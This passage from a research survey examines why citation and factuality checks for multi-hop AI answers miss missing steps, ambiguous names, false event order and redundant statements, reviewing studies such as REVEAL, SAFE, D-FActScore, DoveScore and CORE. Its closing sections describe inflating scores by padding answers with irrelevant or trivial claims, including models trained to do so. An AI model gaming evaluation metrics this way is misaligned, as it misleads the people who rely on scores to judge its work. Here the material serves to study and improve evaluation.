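The Vivaldi answer is missing a different step from the one Yan and colleagues described. It never states that the Rialto Bridge or the Grand Canal is in Venice. The argument would fail there if the place names were invented, but most people who have heard of the Grand Canal know where it is. A strict annotator could therefore defend the label because of this omission, while a lenient one would reject it. A study's single rate for broken chains may combine all these kinds of fault.

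### Support and logic as separate labels

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, recorded unsupported facts and bad inferences separately. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer, from GPT-3, Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2. The questions came in equal parts from four sets: MuSiQue (two-hop questions only), yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps, questions about whether sentences on sport are plausible, and numerical estimates. The main part of the dataset has 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps.

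Annotators first classified each step as introducing a fact, drawing an inference, or both. For a fact, they compared the step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search program. For an inference, they judged whether it followed from the question and the earlier steps, assuming all stated facts were true. For example, an answer might give Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and conclude that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is correct. Jacovi and colleagues split the fact and inference judgments into separate tasks, which different people could do, because they found that thinking about sources interferes with thinking about logic. Five people judged every item in each task.

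Each chain's last step is the final answer, so a missing step usually shows up as an inference that does not follow. One question is whether peaches would be of any use to a black widow. The answer says that peaches are fruit and a black widow is a spider, and infers that they would. Both facts are true, but neither shows that a spider has any use for a peach, and Jacovi and colleagues mark the inference as a logical error. They do allow obvious premises to go unstated. Another question is which New York City team does not host NBA games at the place where Jimmy Carter was nominated for president. The answer names Madison Square Garden, says it is home to the Knicks but not the Brooklyn Nets, and concludes that the team is the Nets. It never states that the Nets are a New York City team, but Jacovi and colleagues present it as correct.

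In the results, 18.5% of the 1,002 chains had a logically incorrect step and 77.3% had a step without full support. Citation checks can miss logical errors in chains that are fully supported. About 227 chains had full support throughout, but only 200 of those were also free of logical errors, so about 27, or 12% of the fully supported chains, contained one. This is a small number of chains, and the errors include faulty arithmetic as well as missing steps.

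The 77.3% figure is not a reliable estimate for current systems. The models in REVEAL answered from memory, and the search for evidence came afterwards. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. The estimation questions also ask for quantities that Wikipedia rarely gives, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Citation has improved since then. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), a study of long answers by models with search tools, cites an evaluation in which systems that answer from retrieved documents now cite correctly in most cases, although longer answers still leave more statements unsupported. If most chains now have full support, the 12% figure is more relevant, though it also comes from models that are long out of date.

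Trained annotators who spent five to ten minutes on a step still often disagreed about both kinds of fault. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for support and 0.46 for logic. Jacovi and colleagues excluded the 18% of answers with a step on which no three of the five annotators agreed, so the rates above describe the clearer cases. The excluded answers contained 52 disputed inferences, of which 42% involved calculations or units, 31% unclear references and 15% world knowledge. World knowledge was the most common cause of disputes about facts, at 26%. Annotators disagreed about what could go unstated, and some would not assume that a civil war takes place within one country or that an animal with prey is a predator.

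### Why good citation checkers were poor judges of inference

Jacovi and colleagues then tested five automatic verifiers on the same steps. Four were general language models given worked examples, and the fifth was the entailment model that ALCE uses for its citation scores. To test support, they asked the entailment model whether a step followed from a Wikipedia paragraph. To test logic, they asked it whether the step followed from the earlier steps.

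The scores below are F1 scores out of 100. A verifier's F1 for a class rises as it finds more of the steps in that class and falls as it raises more false alarms. The support and logic columns give macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for acceptable and faulty steps so that both classes count equally, even though faulty steps are rarer.

| Verifier | Support | Logic | Logic, correct steps only | Logic, incorrect steps only |
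|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 88.4 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 | 90.3 | 64.9 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 | 90.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 86.7 | 32.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 85.1 | 33.8 |

The entailment model scored highest on support and lowest on logic. About 80% of the inferences in the test were correct, so a program that approved all of them would have scored about 44 on logic, only three points below the entailment model, which tended to reject inferences. Jacovi and colleagues concluded that training on simple factual claims does not carry over to complex logical structures. Unstated premises may also have contributed, because an entailment model that requires every premise to appear in the text will reject an argument such as the one about the Nets.

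The general models had the opposite bias and judged too many inferences correct, which is more harmful for finding missing steps. A model that has learned that Stevens recorded for Warner Bros. may judge the inference correct even though the answer never states this fact, much as a knowledgeable human reader would.

Combining verdicts on the steps of a chain produced better results than asking for one verdict on the whole chain. PaLM 2's score rose from 61.9 with a single verdict to 76.4 with separate ones, and GPT-3's rose from 35.6 to 71.9. These results suggest that a verifier should consider one inference at a time, with the earlier steps in view. They are not evidence for checking citations alone, because each step's verdict covered support and logic separately.

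### Checking each step as the model writes it

A verifier that sees the earlier steps can still overlook a missing step, depending on what it checks for. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) describes a method that rates each step for relevance, correct arithmetic and logical consistency, meaning that the step does not contradict an earlier one. Leaving out a step cannot create a contradiction, and the Top Gun answer contains none. The paper describes these conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

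Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, first released in April 2026, built a verifier that looks for missing links explicitly. One model, the generator, writes a single step, which may take one fact from one passage or draw one inference from earlier steps. A second model, the verifier, receives the question, ten passages, the accepted steps and the new step. It returns an error type, a diagnosis and an instruction for what to do next. If the step is faulty, the generator tries again, by default up to three times. The researchers treat a sound answer as a path through a network of facts, in which each fact links two entities by a named relation. They define ten errors in four groups:

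| Group | Errors |
|---|---|
| Procedural | continuing after reaching the answer; adding a step that makes no progress; going off topic; repeating an earlier step |
| Attribution | using a fact that is not in the passages; contradicting the passages; overlooking a fact that they contain; premature attribution |
| Logical | inferring a relation that the accepted facts do not establish |
| Final answer | giving an answer that the path does not reach |

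In a missing step, called premature attribution, the generator connects two entities but skips the fact that should link them. For example, one question asks which of two films, *Un'estate ai Caraibi* or *Her Honor, the Governor*, has the director who died earlier. The generator began by stating that Chester Withey died on 6 October 1939. That statement is true, supported by a passage, and necessary for the final comparison, but no earlier step identified Withey as the director of either film.

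When the generator acted as its own verifier, it approved this step. It then moved on to Carlo Vanzina's death in 2018, compared the dates and answered "Chester Withey", although the answer should have been a film. The separate verifier rejected the step as premature attribution and sent the generator back to establish who directed *Her Honor, the Governor*. The generator then found the other director, compared the dates and named the right film. A citation check would have approved Withey's date of death in both runs. However, the step-by-step method is stricter about order than a finished answer requires, because an answer that gives the date first and identifies the director in the next sentence has no missing step.

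The verifier is a version of Qwen3-8B that Kwon and colleagues trained on 11,515 examples from 5,060 questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. A larger model wrote correct chains and then inserted errors of known types at known places. The researchers looked for recurring mistakes in a first version of the verifier and added 848 hard cases, which raised final-answer accuracy by 2.9 points on average.

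They tested the method on 3,000 further questions from the same three collections, after discarding questions for which they could not trace a continuous path through the gold passages. Five generators with 4 to 14 billion parameters took part. The figures are the average percentages of correct final answers, as judged by a language model:

| Questions | No verification | Generator checks itself | SAFE |
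|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 80.8 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| HotpotQA | 85.5 | 83.7 | 90.3 |
| MuSiQue | 63.9 | 63.3 | 75.6 |
| Average | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |

The average gain over no verification is 8.8 points before rounding, and the largest gain is on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains. Self-checking lowered accuracy for four of the five generators, and for all five when a different model judged the answers. Stronger generators gained less. In tests on 100 questions per collection, SAFE raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 86.7% to 90.0%. On MuSiQue, however, GPT-5.4 mini scored 80% with SAFE and 82% without it.

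These gains in correct answers don't measure how many missing steps the verifier catches or how often it rejects a sound step. Part of the benefit comes from the verifier's instructions. With Gemma 3 12B as the generator, accuracy was 81.9% when the verifier gave only a diagnosis, 85.5% when it gave only an instruction and 86.2% when it gave both. A verifier that has read the passages can direct the generator to the right one even if it misjudged the last step. Kwon and colleagues also retrained the verifier without the attribution group of errors, which lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 2.6 points depending on the generator. Removing this group generally did the most damage, but the group contains three errors besides premature attribution. During testing, 64.1% of all the errors the verifier reported were procedural, such as repetition.

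### Have newer verifiers closed the gap?

Current models reason much better than PaLM 2, so the gap REVEAL found between judging support and judging logic has very probably narrowed. SAFE also shows that a small model can learn to identify a missing step when its training includes examples. But SAFE doesn't repeat REVEAL's comparison, and other recent work gives only partial evidence about whether the gap has closed.

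Some new verifiers still have no error category for a missing step. *SEVA* (June 2026) checks claims against sources by aligning parts of a claim with parts of its source, and explains its verdict step by step. Its six error types are exaggerated numbers, reversed negation, widened scope, shifted dates, substituted entities and fabrication. All six concern one claim and its source, so an answer with a missing step can pass. In mathematics, by contrast, the instructions to the evaluator model in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) list omission, including missing steps and incomplete justification, separately from logical error.

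Results from medicine suggest that verifiers are still more accurate on some kinds of reasoning than others. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), Gemini's verdicts on clinical statements were right 98.0% of the time for questions about cause and effect, but only 49.1% for questions that required combining several clinical details. GPT-4o's figures were 63.4% and 19.7%. The study counted a verdict as right if the verifier approved reasoning that led to a correct answer or rejected reasoning that led to a wrong one. By that standard, a verifier should approve the Top Gun answer because Warner Music Group is correct, so the measure cannot show whether verifiers notice a gap on the way to a correct conclusion.

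*VeriLogic* (November 2026), a paper on training models to reason, argues that probabilistic signals can overlook subtle logical errors and that symbolic verifiers, which test reasoning against formal rules, are stricter. A symbolic verifier would reject the Top Gun answer however much a language model knew about Stevens. It would also reject the Billy Giles answer that ends with the pound until someone added the fact that Belfast is in the United Kingdom. The designer would still have to decide which facts to put in *K*.

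Removing steps from a solution is the most direct way to measure whether a verifier notices missing ones. *C2-Faith* (2026) does this with mathematical solutions of at least five steps, all of which human raters had marked correct. The method deletes 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle part of a solution, keeps the rest in order and asks an evaluator model to judge how complete the reasoning is. Because the deletions are random, some will remove steps that any reader could supply, and an evaluator that overlooks these gaps has not necessarily made a mistake. A version for cited answers could delete only hops that the question requires, and replace the names so that the evaluator could not fill the gaps from memory.

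## Links that can be read in more than one way

An answer can state every fact its conclusion seems to need and still fail to connect them because a word changes meaning between statements, which logicians call equivocation. Suppose a model answers the Billy Giles question with three cited statements: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Ireland, and the currency of Ireland is the euro. The second statement is true only if "Ireland" means the island, and the third only if it means the state. No single meaning makes both statements true, and if the meaning changes between them, the conclusion does not follow.

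A citation check does nothing to keep the meaning fixed. It compares each statement with that statement's own source, and will usually accept the statement if the source supports any natural reading of it. A reasoning chain needs one reading that works for all its statements. Write $s_i^r$ for statement *i* under reading *r* of the answer's words. The two conditions differ only in the order of "every" and "some":

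$$\text{citation check: } \forall i\,\exists r\; (s_i^r \text{ is supported}) \qquad\qquad \text{chain: } \exists r\,\forall i\; (s_i^r \text{ is supported})$$

The Belfast answer meets the condition on the left and fails the one on the right.

### Names, references and arrangement

A link can be ambiguous because two entities share a name, because the answer never resolves a reference, or because of how the answer arranges its facts.

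Wikipedia has articles on two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. If asked when a certain member of a relay team died, a model could state that Dick Hanley swam in the relay and that Dick Hanley died in 1970, and cite a good source for each. The name looks like a bridge entity, but the two statements are about different people, so the conclusion is false and adding another fact can't repair the answer.

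An unresolved reference is often easier to repair. Yan and colleagues give an example from SelfCite, a small model trained to produce citations. It was asked which record label a member of The Bruce Lee Band started, and the gold answer is Asian Man Records. The model's first statement was "Person is part of The Bruce Lee Band". The other three were that Mike Park runs Asian Man Records, that Park started a label in 1989 under the name Dill Records, and that the Asian Man label dates from May 1996. The first two statements are connected only if "Person" is Park. Almost any document about the band would support the first statement, because it is true if the band has any member at all.

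Even if the person is Park, a second ambiguity remains, which Yan and colleagues do not mention. The question asks for a label he started, and Dill Records is the only one the answer describes him as starting. A reader has to guess whether Asian Man is the same business under a later name.

Yan and colleagues labelled this answer broken because it omits the step that identifies the person. The label is reasonable, since adding one sentence would fix the link, as it would a missing step. They also labelled the Ulrich Walter answer broken, though they described its link between the German Aerospace Center and the Lander Control Center as ambiguous. Their results therefore give no separate rate for ambiguous links.

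The arrangement of facts can imply an order or a cause that no source supports. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives an extreme, invented example, which says that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so FActScore, which splits the sentence into separate facts and drops the "because", gives it a perfect score. ALCE checks whole sentences, so it should reject this one, provided the entailment model detects that no source gives the cause. A writer can also imply a connection without using "because". Most readers would see one in "The treasurer resigned in May. The charity's accounts were short by £40,000", but neither sentence states a connection that a citation check could reject.

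### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee tested how models handle shared names by having them write biographies. They took 500 random names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles on people or things with the same name. Each name belonged to 4.6 entities on average. For each name, a search program fetched five Wikipedia passages, and a model had to write a biography from those passages alone, with citations. The passage titles included labels such as "(Swimmer)", so the models often had the information they needed to tell the entities apart.

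Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a football figure with the same name, but a reader would think the biography described one man. The biography scored 100% on FActScore because Wikipedia supports every fact in it. A biography of John Hemming also scored 100%, although it began with the explorer and then gave the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

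Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first asks whom each fact appears to be about. It puts two facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might take them to concern the same individual. For each group $A_i$, it then finds the real entity whose article supports the most facts in the group, and checks the whole group against that article, $C_i^*$. With $A$ for the set of all facts in the text, the score is

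$$\text{D-FActScore} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_i \sum_{a \in A_i} [\,a \text{ is supported by } C_i^*\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a one-person biography contained seven facts about the swimmer and three about the football figure, FActScore would be 1.0 and D-FActScore 0.7. If the biography made clear that it described two men, each group would have its own article and both scores would be 1.0.

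Three freelance fact-checkers applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. They also counted how many people each biography appeared to describe and how many it really drew on.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People apparently described | People actually involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
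| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT's answers usually indicated when they moved on to another person. Llama's almost never did, and its score fell by 16.4 points when the annotators took identity into account. Llama led Tulu, the other open model, by 2.9 points on FActScore but trailed it by 4.8 points on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each fact accurate but does not distinguish the people.

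The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the fall in scores. When GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT replaced the human annotators on the same biographies, Tulu was slightly ahead on both measures. In the automatic scoring of all 500 names, Llama was ahead on FActScore by 0.4 points with one set of worked examples in the instructions and behind by 0.9 with another. Tulu was ahead on D-FActScore every time. All five models in the full test, including a Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore.

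In an appendix, Chiang and Lee argue that citation recall fails in the same way because it also checks one statement at a time. If one sentence cites the swimmer's article and the next cites the football figure's, both citations can be good even though the biography is false. The argument is sound, but Chiang and Lee write that they did not see biographies that combined high recall with a false overall account. Citation recall for the five models was only 55% to 73%, so ordinary citation errors were common. Citations do have one advantage over FActScore here, which is that a reader who opens both sources can see that they describe different men.

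D-FActScore no longer judges each fact in isolation, but it is still an average, so it overlooks missing steps just as FActScore does.

### True events in a false order

Biographies contain few claims about cause, and D-FActScore ignores the order of facts about the same person. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests order directly. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and later goes out with John. A retelling that puts the outing first makes it look like the trigger for the violence, even though every event happened.

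The benchmark has 1,303 source texts, which are transcripts of television episodes and passages of literature, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o mini divided the summary into events in chronological order, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, under instructions to treat each event as happening after the last. Zheng and colleagues measured the shuffling by the share of event pairs whose order it reversed:

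$$\text{shuffle degree} = \frac{\text{number of reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Ten events form 45 pairs. At the easiest of the four difficulty levels, where the degree is 0.80 to 0.90, 36 to 40 pairs are reversed, so the story runs almost backwards. At the hardest, where the degree is 0.05 to 0.15, only three to six pairs are reversed. Two people, one of them an author of the paper, checked 200 of the false summaries. Depending on the level, they judged that the meaning had changed in 96% to 100% of them and that the events themselves were intact in 98% to 100%.

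An evaluator passes the test if it scores accurate summaries higher than reordered ones. AUC-ROC measures this as the percentage chance that a randomly chosen accurate summary scores higher than a randomly chosen reordered one, so guessing gives 50.

| Evaluator | Easiest | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
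| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore performed at chance even when the story's events were in almost reverse order, which is expected because its score does not depend on order. The same model did better when it judged the whole text at once. Its average of 64.23 was the best of any existing evaluator, but still poor. Reading the whole text lets a model notice a false order, but these models often missed it. They were small or mid-sized, and stronger models would probably score higher.

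DoveScore, the measure that Zheng and colleagues propose, adds a check of event order to the check of facts. A model separates event facts ("Dr. Lin submitted her resignation") from descriptive facts ("Octopuses have three hearts") and checks both kinds against the source. It then lists the supported events twice, in the order of the source and in the order of the summary. The order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists. The full formula is

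$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\cdot S_D$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of event and descriptive facts that the source supports, $S_{EO}$ is the order score, and α is the share of all facts that are events. If a summary has six events and four descriptive facts, all supported, and five of the 15 event pairs are in the wrong order, DoveScore is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.8. FActScore would be 1.0.

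DoveScore's order check raised the average from FActScore's 50.45 to 65.25. That is a large gain over methods that check facts separately, but only one point more than GPT-4o mini scored by reading the whole text. At the hardest level, DoveScore did slightly worse than both whole-text evaluators in the table. Its main advantage is that developers can use a low order score to work out what kind of fault to look for.

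The order score would add little for most multi-hop answers, because their facts tend to be stable relations, such as who owns a company or which city is in which country. If an answer contains no events, α is 0 and DoveScore becomes the share of supported facts, the same as FActScore. The order in which an answer states its facts is also usually irrelevant to whether its conclusion follows. An answer to the Top Gun question can start from Warner Music Group and work back to the film. False order matters mainly when the question itself concerns time, such as which of two directors died first or which team a player joined after leaving another.

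### Rewriting statements so that they stand alone

The usual remedy for unclear references is decontextualization, which means rewriting each statement before checking it so that it makes sense without the rest of the answer. The simplest case is replacing "he" with "Dick Hanley", but the Hanley biography shows that this may not be enough. The rewriter also has to add something like "the swimmer". The claim that Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970 then fails the check, as it should.

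Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, set two requirements for a rewritten statement. It must identify the people and events it is about, and it must add as little as possible, because the evidence has to confirm every extra detail. Their method uses GPT-4's knowledge to check whether several entities share the subject's name. If so, GPT-4 selects a distinguishing feature, such as profession or birth year, and then rewrites the statement using the full answer.

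The test used 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's annotated biographies. A small verifier compared each claim with the articles on everyone who shared the name. A verdict of "supported" counted as correct only if the human annotators agreed and the support came from the right person's article. The last two columns give errors on claims the annotators had marked as supported, as a percentage of all claims.

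| Form of the claim | Correct verdicts, all claims | Correct verdicts, unsupported claims | Error: several namesakes' articles match | Error: only a wrong person's article matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 68.7% | 22.4% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| Prompt from an earlier fact-checking system | 73.4% | 31.9% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 7.9% | 1.5% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 74.7% | 38.8% | 9.2% | 1.5% |

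Rewriting cut the errors in which a claim matched several people with the same name by between a quarter and a half. Errors in which a claim matched only the wrong person's article rose from about six claims to at most eleven, too few to show that rewriting causes them. The verifier still approved most of the unsupported claims under every method. Gunjal and Durrett read 25 rewritten claims from each method and judged about a quarter still ambiguous for two of the methods and 76% for the prompt from the earlier system.

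A rewriter can also choose a reading that the text does not justify, and the verifier then checks the rewritten version. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, give the example of a text describing Quentin Tarantino as an influential director of 1930s cinema. The fact "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", so a true fact turns into a false one. Across the same biographies from 12 models, the average FActScore was 33.0% without rewriting and 44.6% to 47.7% with it, depending on the method. Wanner and colleagues propose giving the verifier the short fact to check and the rewritten version as context. This produced averages from 46.4% to 61.5%. Without human verdicts for comparison, it is unclear which figure is closest to the truth.

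A good rewriter would hide the unclear reference in the Bruce Lee Band answer. It would use the rest of the answer to change "Person is part of The Bruce Lee Band" to "Mike Park is part of The Bruce Lee Band". The new statement would pass the check, and the answer would be scored as if the reference had been clear from the start. The break in the Belfast answer would also go undetected. A charitable rewriter would change the second statement to "Belfast is on the island of Ireland" and the third to "The currency of the Republic of Ireland is the euro". Both are true and supported, so the citation scores would stay perfect. Comparing the rewritten statements would expose the break, because they no longer share a name, but the check never compares them.

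Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) object in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that other methods either ignore ambiguity or assume that it can always be resolved. Their system, Claimify, checks for unclear references and for grammar that allows two interpretations. For example, a sentence stating that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that both advances happened at each company, or only one at each. If readers would probably not agree on the meaning, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it. When it adds words from the context, it usually puts them in square brackets so a person can see what it inferred.

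Declining to interpret an ambiguous sentence is more honest than guessing, but it helps a score only if the score counts the sentences that the system sets aside. If a developer computed citation precision only on the extracted claims, the calculation would omit ambiguous sentences and the average could remain at 1.0. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity and leave that to later work.

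They did measure a related problem, in which a claim counts as supported even though the evidence does not fit its full context. Their example is a sentence describing Miller as the architect of President Trump's immigration policies. If it is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", an article about a John Miller who designs buildings could support it. The full sentence is also true, so the verdict is right, but the source is about the wrong man. They used four methods to extract claims from Microsoft Copilot answers. For between 7% and 10% of the claims, the evidence supported the extracted wording but not the claim with its full context restored, although other evidence supported the full claim. The figure includes cases where the evidence is about the right person but lacks a detail, so it is an upper limit on mistaken identity.

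Current models make few of the simpler errors. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) used three methods to extract facts from biographies with Qwen3.5, a large open model. Two evaluator models judged that 97% to 99% of the facts could stand alone. But their instructions were not to penalise ambiguity that was already in the biography, which is the kind of ambiguity behind a merged Dick Hanley or an unidentified "Person". Liu and colleagues also noticed that the method with the highest share of self-contained facts sometimes added context that the text did not support.

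### Shared names in chains of facts

Chiang and Lee studied biographies, which do not require deriving a conclusion, so their results do not show how often multi-hop answers confuse people who share a name. They also chose names because several people had them, whereas a multi-hop question often contains a description that rules out most namesakes. For example, playing guitar on the Top Gun theme rules out most people called Steve Stevens. The risk is greater at the next hop, where the model looks for facts about a name that was not in the question. A chain-level measure that joins any two statements mentioning Dick Hanley will wrongly accept the path from the relay team to 1970, as a reader might.

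Chiang and Lee's models date from 2023, and more recent evidence on namesakes comes from other tasks. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, used two Claude models to judge whether similar author names belonged to one person. Given paper titles, journals and shared co-authors, the models agreed on only 42% of 372 borderline pairs. Most disagreements involved an uncertain verdict from one model, and the two gave opposite verdicts on just 11 pairs. However, both confidently identified Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim as the same person, apparently because the two share co-authors. These were the hardest cases in the data, so agreement would be higher on ordinary names.

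Other recent systems withhold a verdict or stop when a name is ambiguous. In an audit of name matches described in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), an AI agent mostly declined to judge names that several people or places shared. Its few errors mostly involved namesakes, such as two villages, that it should have declined to judge. The software in *mimeo* (2026), which collects a named expert's public work, checks whether the name is ambiguous before it gathers any sources. If it is, the user has to choose a person, and an unattended run stops. A question-answering system could check each bridge entity in the same way, but it would need an extra search per hop.

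Liu and colleagues also found that even a 2026 model, Qwen3.5, did worse at checking multi-hop claims when it first split them into bare triples of subject, relation and object. They used claims from HoVer, each of which combines several facts, and supplied all the evidence, so the model didn't have to search. Its F1 was 83.9 when it judged the claims whole, 83.6 when it split them into full sentences, and 77.7 when it split them into triples. A smaller version of the model scored 85.2, 83.4 and 78.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that sentences preserve the wording that connects one fact to the next. Of the formats they tested, triples are closest to the atomic facts of FActScore.

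## Supported statements that do no work in the argument

A redundant premise, such as the Burbank address in the Top Gun answer, is a supported statement whose removal leaves the derivation of the answer intact. With *S* again for the answer's statements, *K* for what the reader already knows and *a* for the final answer, a supported statement *s* is redundant if

$$S \cup K \vdash a \quad\text{and}\quad (S \setminus \{s\}) \cup K \vdash a$$

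The test works only if the conclusion follows from the answer's statements. In the Top Gun answer it doesn't, so we have to add a missing premise first, and our choice of premise can change which statements are redundant. If we add "Stevens recorded for Warner Bros. Records", the statement about his album *Atomic Playboys* is redundant. If we add "Warner Bros. Records released *Atomic Playboys*", the derivation needs the statement that the album is his. The Burbank address is redundant in both cases.

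### Citations, corroboration and background

ALCE's precision score penalises a citation that its statement does not need, but it does not measure whether the conclusion needs the statement. The Burbank address therefore gets a full precision score with one good citation, even though the conclusion does not depend on the address.

Corroborating evidence also counts as redundant under the removal test, because the test treats every premise as certain. Readers rarely are certain, so a second source can give them more reason to believe a premise. If two independent sources each had a 10% chance of being wrong about Stevens's label, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. A second statement of the same fact from the same source would not reduce the chance of error.

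Some redundant statements are useful background. Working out who owns the label does not require knowing that Warner Bros. Records is now called Warner Records, but the new name will help a reader who looks up the company. The test identifies statements the derivation does not need, but deciding which of them to cut also requires judging whether they would help the reader.

### Two routes to one answer

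The removal test gives a strange result when an answer reaches its conclusion twice. Suppose a model answers the Billy Giles question with five statements:

1. Billy Giles died in Belfast.
2. Belfast is in Northern Ireland.
3. Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.
4. Belfast is in the United Kingdom.
5. The United Kingdom uses the pound sterling.

Statements 2 and 3 lead from Belfast to the pound, and so do 4 and 5. Each of these four is redundant, because removing it alone leaves a complete route. But a program that deleted all four at once would leave only the place of death. A program that deleted one redundant statement at a time, repeating the test after each deletion, would stop at a valid three-statement answer. The route that survived would depend on which statement it deleted first.

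*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar problem with ALCE's citation precision. For example, an answer might state that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and cite one source for his date of birth and two for the album's release date. Neither release-date source supports the statement alone, and the statement is still supported if either one is removed. ALCE therefore marks both citations as irrelevant, which gives a precision of 1/3, even though removing both would leave the statement unsupported. The paper instead counts a citation as relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if some of the other citations support the statement only when it is added to them. All three citations are relevant under this definition.

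The same idea works for premises. A statement contributes to an answer if there is some group *T* of the other statements such that

$$T \cup K \nvdash a \quad\text{and}\quad T \cup \{s\} \cup K \vdash a$$

Statement 2 passes when *T* contains statements 1 and 3, and all five statements pass in the same way. The Burbank address fails for every choice of *T*. This version treats corroborating statements more fairly, but it also accepts repetition. If an answer states one necessary fact twice in different words, each copy completes the derivation when *T* omits the other, so a separate check for duplicates is needed.

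### How padding hides a bad link

The three-statement Top Gun answer with one wrong citation had a precision of 0.67. If it also included six true statements irrelevant to the question, such as the label's address and its founder's name, each with one good citation, eight of its nine citations would be good. Precision would rise to 0.89, even though the link between Stevens and his label would be no better supported.

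In general, if *b* of an answer's *n* citations are bad and a writer adds *j* good ones, precision becomes

$$1 - \frac{b}{n + j}$$

If one of three citations is bad, adding 17 correctly cited statements raises precision from 0.67 to 0.95. Precision can never reach 1, but a developer who accepts answers above some lower threshold may accept a flawed answer only because it is longer. Recall rises by the same amount, because the added statements are all supported. Averaging over only the three statements that the conclusion needs would keep both scores at 0.67.

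The version with the middle step deleted already scores 1.0, so padding cannot raise its score. Padding can still make the gap harder to see, because the reader has to look for a connection among eight statements instead of two.

### Scores inflated by trivial and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how far a model could raise its FActScore with claims nobody would bother to dispute. They wrote a few sample biographies of trivial statements, and others that repeated easy facts in new words, then used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to produce more examples in each style. They then trained Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 to write this way when given an ordinary request for a biography. The test set had 112 people.

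Their remedy, CORE, selects claims before anyone checks them. It gives each claim *c* a weight based on how surprising the claim is to someone who knows only the obvious. The obvious is a list *H* of statements that hold for almost any subject of a biography, such as "X is a person" or "X breathes", and the weight is

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \big(-\log P(c \mid h)\big)$$

A claim with a probability of 0.95 given one of these statements has a weight of about 0.05, and a claim whose probability never exceeds 0.01 has a weight of at least 4.6. CORE then chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight, provided that no chosen claim entails another. It also limits the share of chosen claims that do not follow from the sentence they came from. The score is the percentage of chosen claims that the sources support.

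| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trained to be trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, trained to repeat | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trained to be trivial | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4 | 5.4 |

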